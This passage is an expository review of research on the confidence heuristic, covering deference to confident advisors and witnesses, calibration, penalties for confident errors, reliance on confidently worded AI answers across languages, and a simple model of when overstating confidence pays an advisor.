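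Deferring to the better-informed partner also made people more accurate. People with a poor composite picked the culprit 7% of the time when working alone and 60% of the time after talking to a partner with a good one. The partners with good composites did slightly worse after the discussion, picking him 66% of the time compared with 73% for people working alone.

These experiments don't prove that confidence itself persuaded people. The researchers varied the evidence, so a student with a good composite had better arguments as well as more confidence. One student, for example, listed the ears, hair, eyebrows and mouth that matched. The better-informed partner prevailed more often in the shape task, which gave people much less to argue about, and this suggests that arguments were not the main cause. But that task was also easier, and it had only two options. People with weak evidence chose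 the better shape 53% of the time when alone, so persuasion can explain only part of the 86%.

The third experiment showed how little people need to say to convey confidence. Half of the pairs talked face to face and half typed messages from separate rooms. The researchers found no difference between the two, although they had expected typed messages to work less well because they carry no facial expressions or tone of voice. Many exchanges were little more than one person naming a shape and the other agreeing. Participants with strong evidence suggested an answer first on 73% of trials, and those who went first more often also persuaded their partners more often.

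That last result held for weak evidence too, with a correlation of about 0.4 in both cases. Someone who quickly suggests a poorly supported answer can therefore get the same deference as someone who knows the answer. More dominant participants prevailed more often, but only among those with weak evidence.

*The communication and influence of confidence and uncertainty* (Wesson, 2005) reports nine experiments on everyday expressions of confidence and doubt. People relied more on a speaker's confidence when they were less confident themselves, for instance on harder tasks. This makes sense, because someone who already knows the answer doesn't need a cue. Listeners also rated more confident speakers as more competent, but liked speakers less if they sounded too confident. A client may therefore hire an advisor she finds rather unpleasant because she thinks he is good.

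### Two advisors with the same number of correct calls

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, studied what happens when the more confident of two advisors knows no more than the other. They also used the term "confidence heuristic", unaware that Thomas and McFadyen had already done so. Their hypothesis came from *Good probabilistic forecasters* (1996), in which Yates and others considered forecasters from the viewpoint of the people who use their forecasts and proposed that people prefer forecasters who make extreme judgments.

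In each of three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors who had judged how likely each of several stocks was to rise in value. The moderate advisor was reasonably well calibrated, and the extreme advisor was overconfident. Both advisors judged 24 stocks and correctly predicted the same number, according to Wake Forest University's press release *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors*. Two thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident advisor.

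In the second and third experiments, which examined why, the advisors' confidence influenced how much students thought the advisors knew. In the third, it also influenced how many correct calls students thought each advisor had made. A call counted as correct if the stated probability was on the right side of 50%. Both beliefs were related to which advisor a student preferred. The students therefore seem to have wrongly inferred that the more confident advisor had done better, and not merely to have liked his confidence.

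Their choice resembles hiring the overconfident Bill over the well-calibrated Ann. A client who only wants to know which way each stock will go loses nothing by hiring Bill, but one who uses his probabilities to decide how much to invest could lose a great deal.

Most students in the experiments preferred the more confident advisor, but a third did not. The advisors were fictional, and Pulford and colleagues note that such research has typically used imaginary scenarios with no money at stake. The preference makes more sense outside the laboratory, where more confident advisors tend to know slightly more. Price and Stone deliberately removed that difference, so confidence did not help their students find the better advisor.

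### Confident manner and uncertain content

Price and Stone's advisors expressed their confidence only through numbers. Other advisors express it through how they introduce their advice, which may not match how certain the prediction itself is. For example, "I'm not sure, but I think the Cubs will win" is a flat prediction introduced hesitantly, while "There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win" is an uncertain prediction stated without hesitation.

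In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) varied the advisor's manner and the content of the advice separately in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. Most participants forecast basketball or baseball games on the day of the game and earned more if they were right. The advice came from well-calibrated betting markets, so it was always good. In most studies, participants then rated how persuasive the advice was and how knowledgeable, competent, credible and trustworthy the advisor seemed.

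Hesitant advisors did badly. Participants gave clearly lower ratings to advisors who began with "I am not sure, but". But they did not generally mark advisors down for uncertain content, as the results for different wordings show:

| Wording of the advice | Rating compared with a flat prediction |
|---|---|
| "There is a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
| "There is about a 57% chance that…" | Higher |
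| "I am 57% confident that…" | About the same |
| "…are more likely to win" | No lower |
| "…will probably win" | Lower |

Participants rated advisors who gave a range of outcomes, such as a combined score between 197 and 217 points, no lower than those who gave a single figure. They were also just as likely to follow the uncertain advice in their own forecasts.

*Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), a blog post by a researcher who produces population projections for local councils, gives the figures for the last two studies, in which participants chose between two advisors. When the first advisor made a flat prediction and the second gave an approximate chance, 82.4% of participants chose the second. When the advisors swapped styles, 16.2% chose the second. In both cases, more than four in five participants preferred the advisor who admitted the outcome was uncertain.

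The exception for "probably" is puzzling because it means much the same as "more likely". Listeners may accept uncertainty about the game but dislike a speaker who sounds unsure. "More likely" describes the two teams, while "probably" can suggest that the speaker is reluctant to commit. This could also explain the lukewarm response to "I am 57% confident", which describes the speaker. However, Woo provides some evidence that listeners don't make such fine distinctions. In five experiments, people paid only limited attention to whether an advisor's wording suited the type of uncertainty they faced.

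Price and Stone's result still holds when manner is separated from content, but it shows less than it first seemed to. Both of their advisors gave probabilities, so neither claimed certainty, and people preferred the one who gave more extreme numbers. Gaertig and Simmons mainly compared a probability with a flat prediction. The only result that bears directly on the size of the number agrees with Price and Stone's. In a laboratory study, people's preference for uncertain over certain advice was greater when the stated probability was larger. An advisor who thinks an event 70% likely therefore seems to lose nothing by saying "70%" instead of "it will happen", but he may still lose the client to a rival who says 90%.

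Gaertig and Simmons showed that advisors gain little by claiming certainty. They concluded that advisors have no realistic incentive to be overconfident, which goes further than their evidence because an advisor can be badly overconfident without claiming certainty.

Advisors who admit uncertainty may also fare unusually well in sport, because fans know that the better team often loses and can tell that anyone who flatly predicts the winner of a close game is claiming too much. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) contrasts the findings with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's claim that people and organisations don't want an unbiased appreciation of uncertainty. Organisations can want a single number for reasons unrelated to trust. According to the blog post, council planners usually ask for one population figure per year, partly because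 uncertainty is hard to explain to elected politicians. A planner may think a range is more honest and still ask for one number because she has to defend a budget.

### Adding a range to a best guess

In *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice* (2023), Gaertig and Simmons measured how much people use advice, which ratings don't show. Their 12 studies had 17,615 participants. People first made their own forecasts, usually of points or hits in upcoming games. They then saw an advisor's best guess, either alone or with a confidence interval, a range that should contain the true figure with a stated probability. For example, some participants saw a prediction that two football teams would score 45 points in total. Others saw the same prediction and a 75% chance that the total would be between 30 and 60.

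In most of the studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own forecast or the advisor's, and a better forecast could earn them a larger bonus. In two others, participants could revise their own number, and the researchers measured how far they moved toward the advisor's (the weight of advice). Participants in one study forecast deaths from COVID-19, and those in another estimated other survey takers' preferences.

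In 11 of the 12 studies, participants were more likely to follow the advice when it came with a confidence interval, although the difference was not always statistically significant. The result did not depend on whether the advice was good or bad, whether the interval was 75% or 95%, or whether people knew how well the advisor had done before.

Gaertig and Simmons suggested two reasons why an interval might help. One is that people who appreciate how uncertain the world is don't believe an advisor who seems to know exactly what will happen. The other is that an interval lets people check their own guesses. A fan who has predicted 70 points may ignore an advisor's estimate of 45, but she can see from a range of 30 to 60 that her guess is probably too high. If the second reason is right, the interval persuades people partly by giving them more information, not only by making the advisor look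 honest.

The studies give honest advisors good reason to add a range to a best guess. They are weaker evidence on whether overconfidence helps an advisor, for two reasons. First, the advice without an interval was still labelled a "best prediction", so participants were not comparing an honest range with a false claim of certainty. Second, the researchers took the intervals from data or betting odds, which made them reasonably wide, and did not test an honest range against a rival's range that was far too narrow. That comparison matters because Radzevick and Moore found that people were more likely to choose advisors who gave more precise estimates.

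In 10 of the 12 studies, the forecast came from a statistical model. People may expect a model to give a range and may not take it as a sign of self-doubt. Only two studies used human advisors, and they covered baseball games and survey responses, so the evidence on human advisors is thinner than the total of 17,615 participants suggests.

### Listeners who distrust high confidence

Some people reverse the heuristic and take lower confidence as a sign of greater expertise. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. People who do well on the test tend to check the first answer that comes to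 mind.

Participants who did poorly took high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those who did well tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident advisors as more expert than highly confident ones. This pattern held whether participants judged one forecaster or chose between two. Palmeira and Heath found evidence for these effects in financial advice, product performance and sport.

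The difference disappeared when the context suggested that the outcome was fairly certain. Reflective people therefore seem to judge confidence by how sure anyone could reasonably be about the question. Someone who is 95% sure which stock will do best next year probably doesn't understand the stock market, but an expert on bridges could be that sure that a bridge will hold a bicycle. For unpredictable events, these listeners reject the confidence heuristic's first premise, because real knowledge of such events makes people less sure.

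This is hard to reconcile with part of Price and Stone's third experiment, in which students with a higher "need for cognition", who enjoy thinking and do more of it, seemed to prefer the extreme advisor more strongly. So did students who scored higher on a measure of right-wing authoritarianism. Enjoying thinking is a different trait from checking one's first answer, and someone who thinks eagerly about two advisors may still assume that experts are sure. Price and Stone's evidence on this point was only suggestive, and Pulford and colleagues found that need for cognition made no difference to who persuaded whom.

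Palmeira and Heath also found that an advisor who makes several predictions seems more expert when his confidence varies more between them. He can seem more expert even if his average confidence is lower, as long as it varies more. An advisor who is 90% sure about one stock and 55% sure about another appears to have looked at each one, whereas being 90% sure about every stock may just be his usual way of talking.

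The resolution listeners are looking for here is valuable. It requires an advisor's confidence to vary, but confidence can vary without tracking accuracy. Someone as accurate as Cora could imitate her by tossing a coin to decide whether to state 85% or 55% confidence in each claim. He would sound just as discerning, but his confidence wouldn't help a listener sort his claims. His Brier score would be about 0.23, worse than Cora's and even Ann's. A listener would need a record of how the claims turned out to tell Cora from the imitator.

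Advisors' confidence also changes how sure listeners are of their own answers. In three experiments by Woo, when the available information was mixed but the advisor was highly confident, people became surer if he agreed with them and less sure if he disagreed. When the information was clear but the advisor was unsure, people often became less sure even though he agreed with them. This happened most consistently when they had been much more confident than an advisor presented as an expert. They seem to have taken the expert's doubt as a sign that the question was harder than it looked.

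### Confident wording from language models, across languages

People now take much of their advice from language models, which can phrase an answer confidently whether or not it is right. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often confidently worded answers were wrong and how often people relied on such wording.

The experiment on reliance included 45 bilingual speakers of English and French, 45 of English and German, and 45 of English and Japanese. Each participant saw 30 hard geography questions in English and 30 in their other language, such as "What is the capital of Kiribati?" Below each question was only the opening of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's…". Participants then chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. Because they never saw the AI system's answer, they had to judge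 the reply by its wording and their general opinion of AI systems.

On average, participants relied on strongly worded replies, such as "I am 100% sure it is", about 65% of the time. The figure was 66% in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. Earlier work by Zhou and others found that people rely even more on plain replies with no expression of confidence. People therefore seem to treat a model's plain answer as a confident one.

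The same bilingual people were more likely to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely use phrases equivalent to "I think" and "maybe", so such a phrase is weaker evidence of doubt than it would be in English. The models also hedged more in Japanese. When the researchers prompted GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to include an expression of confidence in its answers, it used weak ones in 59% of its Japanese answers. In English, 96% of its expressions were moderate or strong. Japanese users partly ignored the hedges, which made the hedges less effective at keeping them from relying too much on the model.

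Rathi and colleagues also gave GPT-4o and two of Meta's Llama models 7,494 multiple-choice questions in each language, covering dozens of academic subjects, and measured how often the strongly worded answers were wrong. They multiplied this error rate by the rate at which people relied on strongly worded answers to estimate how often a person would rely on a wrong answer when the wording is strong.

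| | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People relied on strong wording | 66% | 55% | 62% | 79% |
| GPT-4o: strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11% | 16% | 15% | 15% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: strongly worded answers that were wrong | 38% | 63% | 77% | 70% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers, GPT-4o | 7% | 9% | 10% | 12% |
| Estimated reliance on wrong answers, Llama-3.1-8B | 25% | 34% | 48% | 55% |

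The products in the last two rows are rough because the reliance rates come from geography trivia and the error rates from academic questions. Multiplying them also assumes that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers. The error rates are out of date, since much better models have replaced the ones tested. The reliance rates are less likely to change with each new model because they describe how people interpret wording.

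"Overreliance" is also a questionable description of some of these figures. GPT-4o's strongly worded English answers were right 89% of the time, so it isn't reckless to accept two thirds of such answers without looking them up. The same behaviour would be a serious mistake with Llama-3.1-8B, whose strongly worded answers were wrong 38% of the time in English and more than half the time in the other three languages. Llama was about equally accurate whether it sounded sure or unsure, and GPT-4o was only slightly more accurate when it sounded sure. A user who knows only that an answer came from "an AI" can't tell from a phrase like "I am 100% sure" which of these error rates applies.

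## What happens when a confident advisor is shown to be wrong

According to the calibration hypothesis, people find confident advisors less credible once they turn out to be wrong. This would protect people against empty confidence even if they start by following the most confident advisor. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, treat this hypothesis and the confidence heuristic as competing accounts of whether acting confident makes an advisor more influential. But both can be true if people rely on confidence only until they learn something about the advisor's record. The evidence mostly supports this combination, though advisors can avoid the loss of credibility fairly easily.

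### Witnesses caught in a mistake

Some of the clearest evidence comes from mock jurors, people who read about an invented case and judge it as a jury would. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and Hastie found that an error hurt a witness's credibility more when the witness had been confident about it.

*Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two experiments. In one, 48 students read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a theft on a campus. The key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted being uncertain. In half of the versions, the witness also wrongly claimed that the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. Students found the confident witness more credible than the uncertain one when the testimony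 contained no error, but less credible when it did. A prosecution witness who erred but had admitted uncertainty was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no error.

That leaves only about a dozen students for each version, but the other experiment, with 103 participants, had a similar result. Two witnesses, one confident and one uncertain, gave conflicting accounts of a car accident, and participants at first found the confident one more credible. Participants then learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. This had no bearing on who caused the accident, but participants switched to finding the uncertain witness more credible. The researchers compared the effect to people doubting a clock's first twelve strokes after it strikes thirteen.

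A listener can reasonably trust all of a witness's confident statements less after one of them proves false. Suppose the listener thinks a witness is equally likely to be careful or careless. When a careful witness says he is sure, he is right 95% of the time, and when a careless one says so, he is right 60% of the time. The listener should expect 77.5% of the witness's confident statements to be true. A careless witness is eight times as likely as a careful one to be wrong when he says he is sure (40% compared with 5%), so after one confident statement proves false, the chance that the witness is careful falls from 50% to 11%. The listener should then expect only about 64% of the witness's other confident statements to be true.

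A listener may learn almost nothing about a witness from a mistake the witness was unsure about. If both types of witness are right 60% of the time when they hesitate, the listener has no reason to think less of a hesitant witness who gets something wrong.

### Good excuses and lucky guesses

If listeners reason this way, they should forgive a confident mistake that any careful witness would have made. In a 2008 paper, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney reported that listeners do, and concluded that credibility depends on whether people were justified in their beliefs.

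In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) repeated one of the 2008 experiments online with 108 people. Two witnesses disagreed about which car had caused an accident but identified the same man as a passenger. One witness was confident about everything, while the other was confident about the accident and the weather but not the passenger. Participants then learned that both witnesses had been right about the weather and wrong about the passenger. Finally, they learned that the passenger had an identical twin who was also a friend of the driver.

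In a new experiment with 109 people, the identification was correct only by luck. Participants later learned from security-camera footage that the passenger had his back turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face. The table shows the share of participants who believed the confident witness's account at each stage.

| What participants knew | Wrong, but with good reason | Right, but by luck |
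|---|---|---|
| The testimony only | 63% | 65% |
| Whether the identification was correct | 22% | 74% |
| How good the evidence for it was | 63% | 49% |

The confident witness regained his initial credibility when he had an excuse for his error, but he lost his lead when participants learned that he had guessed, even though he was right. Participants were apparently trying to work out how the witness decides when to be sure. A lucky guess counts against him because he will probably be just as sure the next time he guesses.

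The recovery was not quite complete. On a scale from 1 to 6, the confident witness's credibility fell from 4.38 to 2.67 after the error and rose to 4.07 after the excuse. There was no lasting loss in the 2008 experiment. Outside the laboratory, a confident advisor probably regains credibility less often, because he usually has to give the excuse himself and the listener has to decide whether to believe it.

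Participants also had good reason to turn to the cautious witness after the error. He had been sure about the weather, which he got right, and unsure about the passenger, which he got wrong, so his confidence showed some resolution. The other witness had been equally sure of both. Listeners in these experiments punished overconfidence but not underconfidence. Being unsure of a correct identification did not hurt the cautious witness's credibility, which in the second experiment was 4.03 before participants learned that he was right and 4.10 afterwards.

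### Confidence as a promise

Another explanation for the penalty is that listeners treat confidence as a kind of promise. *Confidence as an expression of commitment* (Vullioud, Clément and colleagues, 2017) starts from the problem that listeners have little reason to believe speakers who can lie or exaggerate without consequence. A speaker can solve this by accepting a consequence, such as a damaged reputation, if her message proves unreliable. The paper suggests that saying "I'm sure" commits her in this way, which gives listeners a reason both to believe her and to hold an error against her.

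In three experiments, participants received the same advice from two people, one confident and one not. They were more likely to follow the confident advisor. When the advice turned out to be bad, they trusted the unconfident advisor more.

The commitment theory also predicts that an advisor whom people followed for some reason other than his confidence should lose less trust when he is wrong, since he staked less on being right. Vullioud and colleagues tested this by having participants choose between advisors who differed in either confidence or competence. Participants followed the confident advisor in the first case and the competent one in the second. Both gave bad advice, and the confident advisor lost more trust than the competent one.

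This result fits the theory, but it has a simpler explanation. After one mistake, people who chose an advisor for his competence still have their evidence of it, but for people who chose him because he sounded sure, the mistake has undermined their main reason to trust him.

The lucky witness is also a problem for the simplest version of the theory, because he lost credibility even though he promised that his identification was right and it was. Pozzi and Mazzarella answer with an idea from the philosopher Katherine Hawley, who argued that a trustworthy person keeps her commitments and also avoids making ones she may be unable to keep. On this view, the witness should not have promised. In practice the two explanations mostly overlap, because to judge whether a speaker makes reckless promises, a listener has to ask what evidence the speaker had.

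### When checking is costly

In all of these experiments, the researchers told participants about the error. Sah and colleagues examined what happens when nobody does. In their first study, accurate advisors benefited from displaying confidence, while confident but inaccurate ones received low credibility ratings, as the calibration hypothesis predicts. In the second study, information about the advisors' accuracy was unavailable or costly to get, and confident advisors were influential whether or not they were accurate.

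Participants in the second study were also less interested in buying data on an advisor's past performance when he was more confident. This follows from the confidence heuristic, since checking seems like a waste of money if the advisor is probably right. As a result, overconfident advisors are among those whom listeners are least likely to check, even though listeners have the most reason to check them.

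Even when people are given an advisor's record, using it takes some effort. In the 2011 paper *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, Tenney and others compared adults with children aged 5 and 6. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before* describes the design. Two witnesses to an accident were each right once and wrong once. One was confident both times, and the other was confident only when she was right. Both then confidently made further statements, and participants said whom they believed.

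Adults chose the witness whose confidence had matched her accuracy, while children chose the one who had always been confident. Adults who had to do another task at the same time behaved like the children. Each witness made one error, so counting errors doesn't help a listener choose between them. The listener has to remember how sure each witness was about each statement and compare that with what turned out to be true. Someone listening to several advisors in a busy meeting may be as distracted as those adults were.

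### Confidence shown through manner

Kennedy, Anderson and Moore found in 2013 that overconfident people could escape the penalty even after others knew how well they had really done. According to Tenney and colleagues' description of the three studies, people who displayed confidence gained higher status while others did not know that the confidence was unjustified. After receiving clear, objective information about everyone's performance, the others still gave the overconfident people no lower status than people who had judged their own ability accurately.

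This seems to contradict the experiments on witnesses. Tenney and colleagues noticed that the witnesses had stated their confidence in words, while the people in Kennedy's studies had mostly shown it through posture and tone of voice. They tested whether this difference could explain the conflicting results.

In their Experiment 1A, 444 people tried to identify emotions from photographs of faces. They then chose a partner for a second round, in which the pair's average score would determine their chance of winning $50. Some participants read statements by the two candidates. The confident one said he had done better than the vast majority of people in the practice round, and the cautious one said he had probably scored below average.

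Other participants watched 30-second videos in which the candidates answered questions about themselves, such as where they were from, but didn't mention the test. The confident candidate stretched his arms over the chairs on either side and spoke in a confident voice, while the cautious one leaned forward, looked down and spoke softly.

At first, 68% of those who read the statements and 69% of those who watched the videos chose the confident candidate. All participants then learned that both candidates had scored below average. After that, 60% of those who had read the statements chose the cautious candidate, but 67% of those who had watched the videos still chose the confident one.

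Tenney and colleagues found the same pattern with female candidates and again in a laboratory experiment with 256 students. Half the students read the written statements and half met the candidates in person. This time the students learned that both candidates had scored about average. The table includes two later experiments that varied what the confident manner seemed to refer to.

| Experiment | How the candidate or advisor expressed confidence | Chose the confident one at first | Chose him or her after seeing the results |
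|---|---|---|---|
| 1A (men) | Written statement | 68% | 40% |
| | Manner | 69% | 67% |
| 1B (women) | Written statement | 69% | 38% |
| | Manner | 71% | 66% |
| 2 (laboratory) | Written statement | 60% | 37% |
| | Manner, in person | 66% | 65% |
| 4 (tablet) | Manner while taking the test | 83% | 47% |
| | Manner during an unrelated task | 77% | 63% |
| 5 (advisors) | Manner, voice and written statement | 71% | 42% |
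| | Manner and voice | 83% | 45% |
| | Manner, with the sound off | 73% | 56% |

Participants in Experiment 1A rated how much they wanted each candidate as a partner and trusted him to do well, on a scale from 1 to 6. These ratings complicate the finding about choices, because after the bad news the confident candidate scored about equally low whether he had boasted in writing (an average of 2.80) or had only looked confident (2.82).

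The bigger difference was in the cautious candidate's ratings. If he had written that he had probably done badly, his rating stayed at 3.19. If he had only looked timid, it fell from 3.07 to 2.45. The results were similar with female candidates. Much of the apparent punishment for boasting in these two experiments was therefore a reward for the rival's honest admission. In Experiment 2, however, ratings fell considerably more for the candidate who boasted in writing than for the one who only acted confident in person.

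### Plausible deniability

Tenney and colleagues explain their results by plausible deniability, the ability to deny having claimed something because nobody can prove otherwise. A candidate who writes that he beat nearly everyone can't deny the claim when his score arrives, but one who sprawls across three chairs can deny that he was expressing confidence about the test, since he may just sit that way.

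In Experiment 3, 462 participants read that both candidates, after scoring poorly, said they had expected to and had never been confident. Participants then rated how believable each candidate was from 1 to 6. The confident candidate averaged 3.63 when he had shown his confidence only through his manner, and 2.33 when he had put it in writing.

People might instead find a confident manner so attractive that they forgive it even when it is unjustified. Experiment 4 was designed to test between the two explanations. All participants watched the same videos of two men answering questions on a tablet. One man nodded and tapped smoothly, while the other moved his head from side to side and hesitated. Some participants believed the men were taking the emotion test, and the rest believed the men were rating products online.

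When participants thought the confident man had been taking the test, he lost his lead after they saw his score, and 53% chose his cautious rival. That is not significantly more than half, so they no longer preferred him but had not clearly turned against him. When they thought he had been rating products, 63% still chose him. If his confident manner were simply attractive, it should have helped him equally in both cases. Its advantage disappeared when people knew what he had been confident about, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from plausible deniability.

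Experiment 5 used advisors, and its results are more mixed. In five-second videos, two employees each recommended two business decisions, and each turned out to be right about one. Some of the 302 students watched without sound, so they could see that one advisor was confident but couldn't tell which decision he was confident about. Even among these students, the confident advisor's lead shrank. 56% still thought he was better at the job, which is not significantly more than half.

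Students who watched the advisors without sound still rated the confident one much surer of his decisions than the cautious one (4.91 compared with 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 6), but they held his confidence against him less than students who heard him speak did. When asked which advisor was right about a further decision, 57% of those who watched without sound chose the confident one. Among students who heard the advisors, 62% chose the cautious one, and this rose to 68% when the advisors had also stated their confidence in writing.

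Kennedy's overconfident group members may have kept their status for the same reason, since people in groups rarely say outright how sure they are. The explanation is plausible, but Tenney and colleagues tested it by having participants judge strangers they had seen for a minute at most. They suggest that friends and coworkers may read a person's manner better because they can compare it with that person's behavior in other situations. If so, a confident manner should protect a consultant or a job applicant more than someone who has worked in the same office for years.

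A listener can remove some of this protection by asking an advisor to state how sure he is of a particular claim, because the advisor can then no longer say that his tone of voice meant something else. But an advisor who has stated his confidence may still protect himself by disputing the evidence that he was wrong. Tenney and colleagues give the example of dismissing test results as inaccurate or unwelcome reports as "fake news".

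### Judging an advisor without feedback

Listeners who never learn the right answers can still compare an advisor's answers with their own. This works surprisingly well under some conditions. Suppose a listener is right with probability $a$ on yes-or-no questions, an advisor is right with probability $b$, and their errors are independent. The chance that they agree is

$$ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

A listener who is right 70% of the time will agree with an advisor who is right 80% of the time on 62% of questions, and with one who is right 60% of the time on 54%. The listener therefore agrees more often with the better advisor, but a difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy produces a difference of only 8 in agreement. Listeners who are guessing need advice most, but they will agree with every advisor half the time, so they can't use agreement to identify the better one.

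Jaquiery and Yeung, in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, summarise a 2021 study by Pescetelli and Yeung in which people came to trust the advisors who agreed with them more often. The effect was strongest without feedback but persisted when people could check the advice against the right answers. People without feedback could also sometimes tell whether advisors' confidence matched their accuracy.

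Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, explain that last result. Pescetelli and Yeung's participants gained trust in advisors who confidently agreed with them. If a listener is usually right, an advisor who agrees with her is usually right too, so the advisor's confidence tends to be justified when they agree.

This method fails when the listener and the advisor make the same mistakes. Two people who both think Sydney is the capital of Australia will confirm each other's error and trust each other more. An advisor can also gain trust by finding out what the listener believes and confidently repeating it.

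In a 2024 paper, Jaquiery and Yeung studied how people choose advisors. In nine experiments with 360 participants, people judged which of two boxes contained more dots, or whether a historical event happened before or after a given year. They first worked with two computer-generated advisors, then picked one of them for advice on each question. Participants could tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones to some extent without feedback, but they also tended to choose advisors who agreed with them. When one advisor was more accurate and the other agreed more often, participants who got feedback overwhelmingly chose the accurate one, while preferences varied widely among those who didn't.

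### Repeated advice from AI assistants

Jones and colleagues studied whether people learn to distrust an AI assistant that keeps giving them wrong answers. Their results show how much any loss of trust depends on feedback. The study didn't test whether confident assistants lose more trust than cautious ones when they are wrong, because it varied the assistants' accuracy but not how confident they sounded.

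In the third experiment, 420 students answered 30 difficult questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence. They then received advice on five of the questions. About half discussed each of these with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and the rest saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. On the first four questions, a "helpful" assistant always argued for the right answer and an "unhelpful" one always argued for the wrong answer. Only some students found out the right answer after each question.

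On the fifth question, every assistant argued for a wrong answer. The researchers chose a question that the student had originally answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average. The table shows how often students switched from their right answer to the assistant's wrong one.

| Type of advice | Feedback | Helpful on earlier questions | Unhelpful on earlier questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Yes | 67% | 21% |
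| Conversation | No | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint | Yes | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint | No | 19% | 16% |

With feedback, students who had talked to an assistant followed the helpful one far more often than the unhelpful one. Without feedback, four wrong answers in a row did not measurably reduce how often they followed the unhelpful assistant. They followed it slightly more often than the helpful one (48% versus 38%), though the difference is not statistically significant.

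Feedback also had a drawback. Students learned from it that the helpful assistant was reliable, so two thirds of them let the assistant persuade them to abandon a correct answer they had felt sure about.

The students were easier to persuade when they were unsure. In the first two experiments, they had little confidence about the last question. With feedback, 95% followed an assistant that had always been right, and 61% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 90% and 89%.

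Unlike Pescetelli and Yeung's participants, these students learned nothing without feedback. The design made learning unusually hard. Each assistant agreed with the student's original answer on exactly two of the first four questions, and the student had been right on two, so students could not use agreement to tell which assistant was better. Most users' conversations with an assistant are not balanced like this. Users might catch more errors if they know the subject fairly well, and fewer if their assistant tends to agree with them.

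The students did notice some of the errors. In the third experiment, those who had conversations without feedback often initially disagreed with the assistant on the early questions. It then persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. They rejected about half of the false claims they had disagreed with, yet they were no less likely to follow the unhelpful assistant on the last question. Without confirmation that they had been right to disagree, they don't seem to have counted the disagreement against it.

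A fourth experiment compared GPT-5, a newer OpenAI model, with human advisors who had the same instructions to argue for an assigned answer. Everyone being advised got feedback. After four correct answers, the model persuaded people to change their minds on the last question 90% of the time, compared with 55% if only two of its four answers had been correct. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, too close to show that their record made a difference. On the first question, before any advisor had a record, the model won over 83% of the people who had disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisors.

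## When overstating confidence pays the advisor

Advisors and witnesses lose credibility for a confident mistake only if someone discovers it. An advisor deciding how sure to sound therefore has to weigh what he gains from confidence against the chance of being caught.

### How much checking deters an advisor

Suppose an advisor is right with probability $p$ and knows $p$. If he sounds certain, he earns 1, which could stand for a sale or a new client, but he loses $L$ if he is wrong and the client checks. The client checks wrong advice with probability $d$. If the advisor states his true confidence instead, he earns $b$, which is less than 1 if clients prefer certainty, and loses nothing when he is wrong.

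Sounding certain earns him $1 - (1-p)dL$ on average. This is more than $b$ when

$$d < \frac{1-b}{(1-p)L}$$

Suppose $p = 0.6$, $b = 0.7$ and $L = 2$. Sounding certain gains the advisor an extra 0.3 at the start. He is wrong 40% of the time and loses 2 for each discovered error, so he would lose 0.8 on average if clients checked everything. He therefore comes out ahead by sounding certain if clients check fewer than $0.3/0.8 = 37.5\%$ of his claims.

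| Case | $p$ | $b$ | $L$ | Certainty pays if clients check less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2 | 37.5% |
| More accurate advisor | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2 | 75% |
| Honesty earns more | 0.6 | 0.9 | 2 | 12.5% |
| Errors cost more | 0.6 | 0.7 | 4 | 18.75% |

In the second row, a more accurate advisor can overstate his confidence more safely because he is wrong less often. But clients probably also pay more for an honest 80% than for an honest 60%, so $b$ should rise with $p$. If $b$ equals $p$, the threshold is $1/L$ whatever the advisor's accuracy, or 50% when $L$ is 2.

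Even if clients check every claim, the advisor still gains by expressing certainty when the loss from a discovered error is small enough. In the starting case, the loss must be less than 0.75. A consultant who will never see the client again may face a loss this small.

The model assumes a fixed rate of checking, but Sah and colleagues found that an advisor can lower it by sounding sure. If clients check half of hesitant claims but only 30% of confident ones, the advisor in the starting case should sound certain, because only the rate for confident claims matters to him.

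The model also leaves out the credit an advisor gains when a client checks a confident claim and finds it right. Suppose this earns him an extra 1 compared with an honest statement. In the starting case, sounding certain would then earn him 0.8 on average even if clients checked every claim, compared with 0.7 for honesty. Checking deters overconfidence only if the damage from the errors it exposes outweighs the credit from lucky successes.

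Finally, the threat of checking works only if the advisor knows how accurate he is. If he is right 60% of the time but believes he is right 90% of the time, he expects so few errors that, with the same $b$ and $L$, no amount of checking would deter him.

### Advisors competing for buyers

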